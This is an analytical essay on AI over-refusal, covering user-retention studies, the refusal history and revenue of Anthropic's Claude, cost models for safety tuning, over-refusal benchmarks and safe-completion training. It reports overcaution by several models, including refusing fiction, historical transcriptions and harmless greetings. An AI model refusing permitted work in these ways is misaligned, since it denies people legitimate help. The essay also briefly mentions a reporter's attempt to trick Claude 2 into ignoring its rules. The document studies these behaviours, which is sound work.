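Stated limitations went with less use the next week in one model and with a lower risk of stopping in another. Both can be true because a student who drops from 30 messages a week to 18 may keep using ChatGPT at that level for a year.

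Ammari and colleagues illustrate the two results with two students. One asked ChatGPT to answer a job interview question about why "you" are qualified to be a community assistant in a student residence. ChatGPT replied that it had no personal qualifications. The student then asked how to answer the question, got an outline, and asked for a sample response, which ChatGPT wrote. The other student asked ChatGPT to compare two pages of a colouring book. ChatGPT said it couldn't see the images, the student replied "dumbass", and the conversation ended.

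The researchers think that people like the first student explain the low risk of stopping, and that people like the second explain the drop in weekly use. But the second student is only known to have left a conversation. The researchers drew their examples from 21 students whose histories spanned at least 35 weeks or whose use had grown by at least half, so the student who swore at ChatGPT was probably one of its more committed users.

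### Why the models can't detect people leaving

The weekly model covers only the weeks between a student's first and last messages. A student's final week has no following week in the data, so the model can't detect whether a refusal made someone quit for good. It also excludes students with less than two weeks of data, such as someone who gave up after a bad first session. Its negative coefficients describe quieter weeks among students who later used ChatGPT again.

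The second model treats a student's last donated message as the moment they stopped using ChatGPT, but every history ended when the student donated it. Someone who started in September 2023 and was still using ChatGPT every day in January would appear to have quit after four months. Ammari and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not measure abandonment. The length of a history depends heavily on when the student first tried ChatGPT, and students with longer histories also had more time to receive every type of message.

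Heavy users also get more refusals, which can make refusals appear to keep people loyal. Suppose an assistant refuses 1% of messages and the refusals don't affect whether anyone stays. There are 1,000 light users, who send five messages a month, and 1,000 heavy users, who send 200. A year later, 40% of the light users and 90% of the heavy users are still active. In the first month, about 5% of the light users and 87% of the heavy users get at least one refusal. Of the people who were refused that month, 87% are still active a year later, compared with 46% of those who weren't.

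Something like this may explain why the paper's seven significant hazard ratios are so similar. All lie between 0.01 and 0.03, whether the message was a wrong answer, a request for code or a draft email. It is hard to believe that each separately cuts the risk of stopping by at least 97%. The model also fits 23 predictors to 36 students, which is fewer than two students per predictor, while a common rule of thumb is about ten. With so little data, a model can produce extreme ratios by chance.

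The weekly results are more believable, but they could reflect coursework. A student may run into many of ChatGPT's limitations while rushing to finish an assignment, then send fewer messages the next week because the assignment is done. Ammari and colleagues note that comparing one week with the next does not rule out such causes. Ruling them out would require choosing at random which students ran into a limitation, and nobody did this.

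### Whether apologies brought students back

ChatGPT's apologies have the largest coefficient. From this, the researchers propose that students get satisfaction from having a failed exchange put right, beyond the value of the corrected answer, which they call "repair gratification". If so, providers should care more about how an assistant handles its failures than about how often it fails. That would be surprising, because in laboratory work on trust repair, an apology without a promise did little to bring people back.

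The coefficient is weak support for the theory. Apologies usually occur in the same exchanges as wrong answers, frustration and rephrased requests. If a week had one standard deviation more of all four, the predicted change would be:

30.75 − 9.37 − 11.93 − 12.62 = −3.17 messages

So a week with more breakdowns of this kind, including apologies, predicts slightly less use. When predictors rise and fall together, a regression can't easily separate their effects and can give one a large positive coefficient and the others negative ones. The researchers removed closely related types from the model of stopping but kept all 42 types in the weekly model.

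The labels overlap too. Six of the eight examples given for wrong or inconsistent answers contain an apology, and "You are correct, I apologize for the mistake earlier" is an example for both labels. The gap between +30.75 and −9.37 therefore depends partly on how GPT-4o sorted nearly identical replies.

An apology may also just be a sign of unfinished work. In one 91-turn debugging conversation, ChatGPT apologized in 15 turns and never produced a working fix. Someone with a broken program and a deadline has good reason to return the next week, whether or not the apologies were satisfying. Ammari and colleagues warn against designing assistants to apologize more often, because the count includes apologies both with and without a correction.

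The finding is even less relevant to a provider that has wrongly refused someone. Most of the apologies in the logs followed mistakes, often ones the student had pointed out, whereas a refused user has no faulty answer to correct.

### Surveys of trust and willingness to delegate

Surveys can measure trust, which the logs do not. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked 192 people, nearly all in Germany or Switzerland, mostly open-ended questions about how false but plausible statements by language models had affected them. Trust was unchanged for 49%, slightly lower for 20% and significantly lower for 31%.

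These figures don't measure the effect of one bad answer in ordinary use. Only 68% of the users were sure they had experienced a hallucination, and some lost trust when the survey showed them an example. One of them wrote, "Let's see if I'll stop using ChatGPT altogether," but Ryser and colleagues did not follow up.

About 58 people had a significant loss of trust, but only about 35 participants used language models monthly or less. At least 23 of the 58 must therefore have used them every week, though some may have lost trust only minutes after reporting how often they used them. Others trusted the information less when errors mattered more. One participant trusted it completely "if it's ok to be wrong", but only 70% to 80% when it had to be correct. Similarly, in the worked example of the hot stove effect, only urgent requests went elsewhere.

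In another survey, more than 1,000 Americans became less willing over ten months to delegate tasks to AI or disclose information to it. The decline was largest for personal matters, while willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly stable. This result comes from a summary by WRKdefined, a podcast network, which gives no figures and doesn't name the researchers.

The design closely matches that of *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction*, a project of the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a research institute in Tübingen, Germany. *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (Henestrosa, 2025) describes six rounds of surveys, mainly of people who already used AI, between September 2024 and July 2025. Participation fell from 1,007 people in the first round to 434 in the last, according to Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation*.

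Because 57% of the participants dropped out, the size of any decline is uncertain. If people who had lost interest in AI were more likely to drop out of a survey about it, the true decline was steeper than the remaining participants' answers suggest. None of the measures Ehrhardt lists is about refusals, so nothing links the decline to refusals.

Lower willingness doesn't necessarily mean less use either. In a doctoral thesis described in IWM's *When and how do we decide to use AI?* (2026), Ehrhardt found that trust alone doesn't determine whether people use AI or follow its recommendations. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) found that 20% of 1,106 employed Americans had AI doing at least one task they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. These workers answered different questions from the people in the panel, so their results don't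 conflict with the panel's.

The panel shows why a study of users who get a refusal needs a comparison group, since some of them may have been losing interest in AI anyway.

### What company records could settle

No AI company is known to have published an analysis of whether users come back after a refusal. A provider's logs would show when each refusal happened, whether it came from the model or a separate filter, and what the user asked for in the following months. The provider also knows when it changed the filter.

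The most useful figure would be how often people repeat the kind of request that was refused, since total use can hide a drop in those requests. Suppose that 60% of users who got help with a malware question ask another within three months, compared with 45% of similar users whose question was refused. The provider then fixes the filter. If the gap is still 15 points half a year later, the effect of the refusal has lasted beyond the fix. If it has shrunk to three points, most of the users who had stopped asking such questions because of the refusal have started again.

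The two groups would need to have used the assistant about equally beforehand, or the problem with heavy users would return. The threshold comparison from the ideal study would mostly solve this, but it would not show where the missing users had gone.

Outside researchers could get part of the answer from donated chat histories. ChatGPT can now look at images, search the web and run code, so many of the limitations in the students' logs no longer exist. Researchers could ask for new exports from people who were once told that ChatGPT couldn't see a picture, and check how long they took to try another. Unlike the provider, they could also ask these people how they learned that ChatGPT had changed and what they had used in the meantime.

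## Claude after its over-refusing models of 2023

Outsiders don't have AI companies' logs, so they can only look at how a whole product did after its maker reduced wrongful refusals. Anthropic's Claude is a good case because its 2023 models had a reputation for over-refusal, Anthropic published refusal rates for the last of those models and its successors, and the company's recent revenue is public. Anthropic replaced these models long ago, so their refusal rates don't describe Claude today.

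### Claude 2 and Claude 2.1

Anthropic released Claude 2 on July 11, 2023, and opened a website where anyone in the United States or Britain could use it. The announcement, *Claude 2* (2023), reports that the model was twice as good as its predecessor at giving harmless responses to a large set of harmful prompts. It doesn't report how often the model refused harmless requests. A test that uses only harmful prompts can't detect over-refusal, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

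According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic's Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version*, Claude 2 refused a reporter's requests for a poem, a story and a news article, and would give information only as bullet points. It also refused, with better reason, to supply bullying nicknames or to ignore its rules when the reporter tried to trick it. One reporter's test can't show how often ordinary users ran into refusals. Anthropic probably had no rule against creative writing, because its announcement advertised Claude 2's ability to write long stories.

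Claude 2.1 followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 2.1* (2023) reports that it made half as many false statements as Claude 2 and was "significantly more likely to demur" when it would otherwise have been wrong. Anthropic's *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* describes the test, a list of 150 factual questions, many of them very hard. One question asked for the fifth most populous city in Bolivia, and admitting not knowing was better than naming the wrong city. Anthropic had made the model decline more often when it didn't know the answer. This was sensible, but participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment were less satisfied with such refusals than with doubtful answers.

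Neither document gives a rate of wrongful refusals. The announcement says users had asked for more accurate answers and the ability to submit longer documents, but it doesn't mention complaints about refusals.

### What changed with Claude 3

Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), the technical report on three replacement models announced that March, acknowledges that Claude 2.1 tended to refuse harmless prompts. In one example, Claude 2.1 declined on ethical grounds to help with a science fiction novel, while Claude 3 Opus, the largest of the new models, outlined a structure for it.

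Claude 2.1 wrongly refused 35.1% of about 200 prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. Claude 3 Opus refused 9%. Both models would have refused a much smaller share of everyday requests, because few of those sound dangerous.

A model can also do well on XSTest by answering everything. Anthropic therefore ran a second test on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, some of them toxic. It reported that the Claude 3 models refused harmless prompts much less often than their predecessors while still recognizing real harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, made fewer wrongful refusals than Claude 3 Opus and more justified ones, according to Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum*. This suggests Anthropic's models were getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones,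 not just becoming more permissive.

Anthropic built a third set of tests from prompts that Claude 2.1 had wrongly refused, using feedback from customers and users. Such a collection helps developers find faults but exaggerates any improvement. If two models each refuse a random 10% of harmless prompts, and testers collect the prompts that the first one refused, the first model will refuse 100% of the collection and the second about 10%, though neither is better. XSTest doesn't have this flaw, so it is better evidence that Claude improved.

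Some refusals also came from outside the model. When Anthropic's automated systems flagged a prompt as breaking its rules, they instructed the model to respond more cautiously, and they blocked the most harmful prompts. A user whose harmless prompts kept triggering these systems may have noticed less improvement than the test results suggest.

### Complaints after the fix

Claude's cautious image outlasted Claude 2.1. In June 2024, the Axios article *Claude, Anthropic's ChatGPT rival, has many scruples* called it "ChatGPT's more decorous and careful cousin", although the reporter found little difference between the answers of Claude, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. This fits the idea that a bad impression can last after the problem is fixed. But Anthropic also promoted Claude as the safer assistant, so the image may come as much from marketing as from memories of refusals.

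At least one customer left after the improvement. In a LessWrong post, David Althaus described cancelling a Claude subscription and signing up for ChatGPT because Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept refusing to work with texts about extremism. It would not transcribe a page from a book about Yigal Amir, who assassinated Israel's prime minister in 1995. Earlier, it had refused to transcribe other parts of the book, to help with a passage from the Quran and to give details about Tuol Sleng, a Cambodian prison. Althaus had eventually persuaded it to help in all the earlier cases but grew tired of having to.

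Another forum user told Claude that the passage about Amir was for teaching history, and Claude translated it into Hebrew on the first attempt. The explanation may well have helped, although Althaus had made a different request, for a transcription of an image.

Althaus left after many refusals, so this account doesn't show the effect of a single one. It does show that an average improvement may mean little to someone with unusual needs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made fewer wrongful refusals than any earlier Claude model for which Anthropic had published comparable tests, yet it kept refusing the texts Althaus worked with. Althaus hoped Anthropic would change Claude "so I can continue using it again". The thread doesn't record whether that happened.

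Over-refusal later became a problem again. In April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, filed more than 30 reports of safeguards wrongly flagging harmless content, according to SC Media. Complaints had been rising since October 2025, perhaps partly because the number of users was growing. In June, customers reported that Claude Fable 5 was refusing innocuous questions (Claburn, 2026, *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*). Anthropic had warned that its safeguards would catch some harmless requests and said they triggered in under 5% of sessions. Someone who gave up on Claude in 2023 and came back in 2026 might therefore have met wrongful refusals again.

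### Revenue from 2024 to 2026

Claude's business grew enormously over these years. The table shows Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which projects current revenue over a full year, usually by multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12. The January 2025 figure comes from Walker (2026), *Anthropic Revenue Hit 14 Billion Run Rate by February 2026*, and the October 2026 figure from EconoTimes (2026), *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*. The others come from company statements that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) collected.

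| Date | Run-rate revenue |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Under $0.14 billion |
| January 2025 | $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion |
| February 2026 | $14 billion |
| April 2026 | $30 billion |
| May 2026 | $47 billion |
| October 31, 2026 | $81 billion |

Anthropic said in February 2026 that its run-rate revenue was $14 billion and had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. That implies a run rate of less than $140 million in February 2024, the month before Claude 3 came out. By October 2026, it had risen at least 500-fold from that level, so a reputation for over-refusal clearly didn't prevent Claude's commercial success.

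The same statement implies that revenue grew more than tenfold in the year to February 2024. Claude 2 and 2.1 were Anthropic's main models for more than half of that year, so revenue grew very fast both before and after the fix. The fix may have helped, since tenfold growth is much harder to sustain from a larger base, but these figures can't show that it did.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue was nearly $17 billion, 12 times as much as a year earlier (Kitson, 2026). That was about 45% more than in the second quarter, compared with a rise of about 145% from the first quarter to the second, based on the first-quarter figure in Fortune (2026).

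In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz links the slowdown to a period when Claude compared poorly with its rivals. Customers disliked several versions of Opus, OpenAI's new model was impressive, and Fable came with unwelcome data retention terms. Refusals may have contributed, since Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 both drew complaints about them. But total revenue doesn't show which customers left over refusals and which preferred a rival for other reasons.

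### Why growth does not show that refused users came back

A product can grow quickly while the people it let down stay away. Suppose an assistant has 1 million users and wrongly refuses 50,000 of them. Half of those 50,000 leave for good, while 2 million new people join. The number of users is then:

1,000,000 − 25,000 + 2,000,000 = 2,975,000

Use has nearly tripled, although 25,000 people never return. If they had all come back, the total would have been 3 million, less than 1% higher. Someone with only the total could not detect this loss without knowing the number of newcomers to within about 1%.

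The loss would be even harder to see in revenue. If the 25,000 had each paid $20 a month, their departure would cost Anthropic $6 million a year, less than 0.01% of its run rate in October 2026. The same amount would have been more than 4% of its run rate early in 2024.

Totals also don't separate people who left and returned from people who never left. Many users may have tolerated refusals because Claude was useful for other things. A critic quoted in The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* thinks Anthropic is betting that people trust its brand enough to put up with them.

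Meta's Llama 2, released a week after Claude 2, had a similar reputation for over-refusal but is even harder to learn from. It is an open-weight model, so people who disliked its refusals could retrain it instead of leaving, and download counts don't show who still uses it.

### Other causes of growth

Claude 3 improved on earlier models in many ways besides refusing less. It could analyse images, which earlier Claude models couldn't, and in Anthropic's tests, specialists in fields such as law, medicine and finance preferred the mid-sized version to older Claude models 60% to 80% of the time. Three months later, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems in an internal programming test, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus. A programmer who returned to Claude that summer might have done so because it was better at coding, without noticing any change in refusals.

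Programming became central to Anthropic's business. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) attributes the rise in the company's run rate from $9 billion to $47 billion mainly to adoption by companies and to Claude Code. In June 2026, the financial data company PitchBook (2026) reported that businesses provided 80% of Anthropic's revenue and that more than 1,000 customers had contracts worth over $1 million a year. By October, 11,900 customers were above $100,000, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

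Most of this money therefore comes from a different kind of customer than the people who tried a free chatbot in 2023. The person who signs a company's contract is often not the one whose request Claude refuses. An employee might stop asking Claude about security while the employer renews the contract and adds staff to it.

Investors use net revenue retention to compare what last year's customers pay now with what they paid then, so it can rise even when customers leave. PitchBook conservatively estimated Anthropic's at 140%. A company would reach that figure if 100 customers each paid $1 last year, 20 of them left, and the other 80 now pay $1.75 each.

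### What data on individual users would show

If Anthropic kept suitable records, it could use the release of Claude 3 in March 2024 to see whether people return after a fix. It could take accounts that had become inactive before the release and separate those whose last conversation included a wrongful refusal from similar accounts that had stopped for other reasons. It could then count how many in each group became active again over the six months after the release.

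Suppose 10% of former users who had never been refused came back. That figure would reflect the better models, the publicity and anything else that might attract former users in general. If 15% of those who had been refused came back, the reduction in refusals probably attracted some of them. If only 5% did, a bad impression may have kept the others away, or they may have found another assistant that suited them. Anthropic would have to ask them to know which.

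For business customers, the records would have to track individual employees instead of company accounts. The users whose complaints went into the tests for Claude 3 would be the easiest to contact. They may also have been the most likely to return, since people who complain about a product often want to keep using it.

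## How to count the cost of wrongful refusals in safety tuning

A provider that knew exactly how many refused users came back would still have to decide how many wrongful refusals to accept. Safety tuning, the training and filtering that determine which requests an assistant refuses, can go wrong in two ways. The assistant may refuse legitimate requests, or it may help people who mean harm. A provider can usually reduce one error by accepting more of the other.

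A filter can't distinguish an investigator's malware log from an attacker's, so a stricter blocking threshold stops more of both. Training can have a similar effect. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares methods for making small models safer. One method, R2D, made models refuse most harmful requests, but it often made them refuse many more harmless ones too. Another, SafeChain, reduced refusals of harmless requests but gave little protection against harmful ones.

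The following example uses invented numbers. An assistant receives 1 million borderline requests, of which 1% are harmful, and its provider can choose between two policies.

| | Policy A (strict) | Policy B (lenient) |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests wrongly refused | 5% of 990,000 = 49,500 | 1% of 990,000 = 9,900 |
| Harmful requests assisted | 20% of 10,000 = 2,000 | 30% of 10,000 = 3,000 |

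Policy A refuses 39,600 more legitimate requests than policy B, while B helps with 1,000 more harmful ones. A is therefore better only if helping with one harmful request does more than 39.6 times as much harm as one wrongful refusal.

A provider can sometimes reduce both errors at once, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it then faces the same choice again with a more accurate model.

### What over-refusal tests measure

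According to *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), the best-known tests are XSTest and OR-Bench, which both consist of harmless prompts that sound risky, and Claude 2.1 refused about a third of the XSTest prompts. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) describes two newer tests, XSB and MS-XSB. MS-XSB covers conversations of several turns, such as a language lesson in which the model follows the first instructions and then refuses an equally safe one. A refusal at that point may do more harm than one at the start because the user has already put work into the conversation.

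Since such tests reward answering everything, researchers also need to measure harmful assistance. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* combines the two errors in an F1 score, a standard measure for programs that sort cases into categories:

F1 = 2 × harmful refused ÷ (2 × harmful refused + harmless refused + harmful assisted)

On the million requests in the example, policy A scores 0.24 and policy B scores 0.52, so B looks much better. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, A scores 0.86 and B scores 0.82, so A looks better. A developer could therefore choose the wrong policy just because the test has a different share of harmful prompts from real traffic. The score also doesn't measure how much damage a harmful answer does or how badly the refused users needed help.

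The stakes of wrongful refusals can affect total harm as much as the refusal rate does. If 99% of wrongful refusals do 1 unit of harm each and the other 1%, which happen in emergencies, do 500, the average is about 6. Two assistants with the same rate of over-refusal could therefore differ sixfold in the harm they cause if only one of them refuses people in emergencies. The over-refusal tests end with the model's reply, so they don't measure whether anyone would ask again.

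### Reported rates in 2026

When developers release new models, they publish system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on topics such as its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. Yet Fable 5 is one of the models that blocked Hugging Face's investigation. Both can be true because the filters around a model can block much of one profession's work even if the model itself rarely refuses sensitive questions.

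Figures for Fable 5 vary enormously with what testers count. Anthropic reports that under 5% of sessions involve "fallbacks", in which the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* says the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The filters might make Fable useless for a biologist's work, even though an office worker might never notice them.

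Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Which set is fairer depends on whether the older model can do the task. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's view that a fallback is "a far better experience than an outright refusal". That is probably true for most questions, but someone who chose Fable because Opus 4.8 had failed at the task gains little from another Opus answer.

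Later cards describe progress in words rather than numbers. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A slightly more lenient policy could produce this pattern, but so could other changes to the model. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also made fewer unnecessary refusals. If both are true, Astra is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or at finding safe ways to answer them.

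Testing a model through its programming interface (API) may underestimate how much moderation ordinary users encounter. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) submitted 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT through both their websites and their APIs. According to Lantern's summary, one automated judge found moderation in 18% of the website responses, compared with 9% for Gemini's API and 13% for ChatGPT's. A different classifier found it in 82% of website responses and 58% of API responses. The websites were more restrictive on both measures, but the choice of judge affected the results much more than the choice of interface. Rates from different developers are therefore hard to compare unless the same judge labelled them.

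### Adding the cost of lost use

To include lasting effects, a provider can split the cost of a wrongful refusal into two parts:

cost of one wrongful refusal = c + q × v

Here c is the immediate cost, q is the chance that the refusal makes the person stop using the assistant, and v is the value of the use they lose. Policy A is better than policy B if one harmful assist costs more than 39.6 times this amount. The table assumes an immediate cost of 1 and a 5% chance of losing the user.

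| Value of the lost use | Cost of one wrongful refusal | Break-even cost of one harmful assist |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 1 | 39.6 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 6 | 237.6 |

The lasting harm from refusals barely affects the choice of policy unless people lose much more than a minor convenience by leaving. If they do, it matters more than everything else about the refusal, and a provider that ignores it will set its filters too strictly. Under policy A, the extra refusals would drive away 1,980 people. If each person's lost use is valued at 100 units, the total loss would be 198,000 units, compared with 39,600 from the refusals themselves.

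This calculation assumes that each refusal affects a different person. An assistant may refuse a security team dozens of times in one investigation, but the provider can lose that team only once, so multiplying the number of refusals by a fixed chance of leaving would overstate the loss. The value of lost use should be how much more useful the assistant would have been than whatever the person uses instead, which is close to zero for someone who moves to an equally good rival.

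Nobody knows the right value for q. Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of long-term abandonments came after a single failure to make progress. That is a share of the people who left, but q must be a share of the people who experienced a failure. Suppose 10,000 customers each have at least one failure, and 45 of them leave for good after a single failure while another 55 leave after several. The 45% figure would be correct even though fewer than one in 200 customers left after a single failure.

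### What refused users do next

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, made the best estimate so far of how a refusal changes what people do in real conversations. A language model's output is partly random, so the same model may answer one person's prompt and refuse a nearly identical prompt from another. If chance decides who is refused, comparing what the two people do next is close to a randomized experiment.

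Kireyev used two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and looked only at prompts that a moderation tool scored as at least slightly risky. The study measured whether the user sent another message after the model's first reply. Of 19 combinations of model and collection, 13 had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal reduced the share of people who continued by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

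Comparing refused users with everyone else would have been misleading, because people who send risky prompts tend to stop early whatever the reply. For one model, Koala-13b, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue, but the gap shrank to 3 points after Kireyev adjusted for what they had asked. A company would have the same problem if it compared refused and unrefused users in its own records without matching their requests.

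The effect also depended on who was using the model. For the same version of GPT-4o, a refusal reduced continuation by 7.6 points in general traffic and by 2.9 points in a sample with more risky prompts. The wording of a refusal may matter too. For a November 2023 version of GPT-4, short refusals reduced continuation by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6, which fits experimental evidence that people mind unexplained refusals more.

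Continuing a conversation after a refusal isn't always a good sign. In one sample of GPT-3.5 conversations, users who had been refused appeared more likely to send another message, though chance could explain the difference. About 41% of the messages after a refusal were blank, which made the model try again. Of the rest, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request. A company that judged its filters by the number of messages would have counted these repeated attempts as engagement.

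These estimates don't give the chance of losing a user, which the cost formula needs. A user may close a conversation and open another an hour later, or send one more angry message and then leave for good. Kireyev also didn't separate wrongful refusals from justified ones, which are meant to make people give up on harmful requests. Both collections included many enthusiasts and testers, who probably react differently from a nurse or a security analyst with a deadline.

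The method works worst when refusals are predictable, which is where a provider might most want to use it. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky prompts, so predictably that Kireyev had too few similar answered prompts to estimate the effect precisely. A filter that always blocks malware logs would cause the same problem, and a provider would need to compare requests just above and below the filter's threshold instead.

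### A company's loss and society's loss

The money a provider loses when a customer leaves can be very different from the harm to that customer or anyone else. A provider will naturally think about lost customers when deciding how strict to be, but that doesn't measure the harm.

| What the refused user does | Loss to the company | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to an equally good and safe rival | The customer's payments | Almost none |
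| Goes back to slower or less accurate work | The customer's payments | The value of the better work |
| Moves to a model with weaker safeguards | The customer's payments | Any added risk, less any gain from better help |
| Stops using an assistant that was harming them | The customer's payments | None, and probably a gain |
| Keeps subscribing but avoids one subject | Little or nothing | The value of the help they miss |

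Companies will tend to overestimate the social harm of the first outcome and underestimate that of the last. The hot stove effect suggests that the last outcome is the most likely form of long-term disuse. For example, a doctor might pay for an assistant for years but never ask it about overdoses again after one refusal.

Companies also have private reasons to be too strict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, lists protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. A company may be sued if a customer dies because its assistant helped them hurt themselves, but probably not if the assistant wouldn't discuss their symptoms and they died as a result. Harm from disuse is rarely recorded, because nobody knows what the assistant would have said or whether the person would have acted on it. If companies adjust their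 filters mainly in response to recorded harm, they will refuse too much.

The harm done when an assistant helps with requests it should have refused is also under-recorded. A criminal who gets useful help won't report it, and investigators may never find the conversation. So we can't assume that the missing records would all support looser filters.

Refusals can harm people who never use the assistant. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* describes tests in which widely used models from five companies were significantly less likely to criticize governments that restrict free expression. The Board suggests that this spreads the effects of those governments' laws to users elsewhere. If an assistant refuses to write a criticism for a journalist, the journalist's readers may never see it, and measures of customer retention don't include those readers.

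### Where refused users go

Strict filters also prevent less harm if people can get the same help from another model. Suppose policy A refuses 1,000 more harmful requests than policy B, but half of the people who sent them get equivalent help from an open-weight model. Policy A then prevents only 500 harmful assists, so to break even, each one prevented must outweigh 79.2 wrongful refusals instead of 39.6. The legitimate users it turned away may also end up using a model with fewer safeguards when they need them, for example in a mental health crisis.

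In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) examined how refusals affect competition between language models. They used votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to estimate a discrete choice model, which infers how much people value each feature of an option from the options they pick. The estimates covered both whether people send risky prompts and which language model they then prefer, given that some may refuse.

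One study found that proprietary models gave better responses and held larger market shares, but refused more often. Those refusals led some people with risky prompts to use weaker open-source models, which made the market less concentrated. If regulators required every model to follow the same moderation policy, open-source models could lose their advantage with these users, which would strengthen the leading proprietary companies.

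The result supports the idea that refusals push some people towards less guarded models, as they did in Hugging Face's case. It also suggests that this is not entirely bad, because refused users can switch when a market has several strong suppliers, which reduces the harm from each wrongful refusal. However, attackers can switch too. Votes on a comparison site are also a rough guide to market shares, because visitors can easily pick a different model for every prompt. A company with contracts, trained staff and software built around one assistant will switch less readily.

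### When rare harm outweighs the rest

The break-even figures treat all harmful assists as about equally harmful, but most probably do little harm and a few could do a great deal. If one harmful assist in a million led to a disaster as harmful as 100 million wrongful refusals, the expected harm of each harmful assist from disasters alone would equal that of 100 wrongful refusals. When lost use is worth 5, this is above the break-even of 49.5, so the strict policy is better. When lost use is worth 100, it is below the break-even of 237.6, so the lenient policy is better. If the chance of disaster were one in 100,000 instead, the expected harm would equal that of 1,000 wrongful refusals, and the strict policy would be better in both cases.

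No experiment can distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in 100,000 before a disaster happens. For requests that could help someone build a biological weapon, a provider could therefore reasonably accept many wrongful refusals, including some that drive users away for good. Requests for help cheating in a video game carry no comparable risk, so even a small lasting drop in reliance would justify answering them. A single refusal threshold for all subjects will be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

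Biology also shows why a low refusal rate is not a goal in itself. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, OpenAI let outsiders test versions of the model with different safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) found that an early version without separate biological filters rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening, presumably the checks meant to keep dangerous genetic material from people who might misuse it. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request on the test. Versions with all the planned safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so the change added a second layer of protection in case the filters failed.

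Refusals will now block legitimate work by some scientists who study screening. Even if all of them switched to a rival assistant, the loss would be small compared with a serious chance of helping someone release a pathogen. Their leaving also wouldn't affect the assistant's other users.

People may be as happy with dangerous answers as Nahar and colleagues' participants were with wrong ones. A company that adjusted its filters until complaints stopped might therefore increase both misuse and misinformation. Kireyev similarly warns that a company could use *RAW*'s estimates to maximize engagement by refusing fewer harmful requests.

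### Safe answers in place of refusals

OpenAI has tried to reduce the conflict by training models to give whatever help is safe instead of choosing between a full answer and a refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. The paper illustrates the problem with two versions of a question about igniting fireworks material from a distance. Both asked for the same technical details, but one sounded like an engineering exercise and the other sounded slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered the first in full and flatly refused the second because it had learned to judge the user's apparent intent, which anyone can disguise by rewording a question.

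With safe completion, the model first learns from examples to choose among a full answer, a limited answer without practical details, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In a later stage, separate models score its responses between 0 and 1 for helpfulness (h) and safety (s), and it learns to maximize their product:

reward = h × s

A dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal gets little reward because it is safe but unhelpful. For example, a full answer that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety gets a reward of 0.1. A bare refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety also gets 0.1. General guidance that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.6, so the model should learn to give the guidance. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal clearly or pointing to a safe alternative.

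Yuan and colleagues compared two otherwise similar models, one trained to refuse and one trained for safe completion, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model gave safer responses to ambiguous prompts and about equally safe responses to clearly harmless and malicious ones. Its safe responses also scored higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, slightly for harmless and ambiguous prompts and by more than a point for malicious ones.

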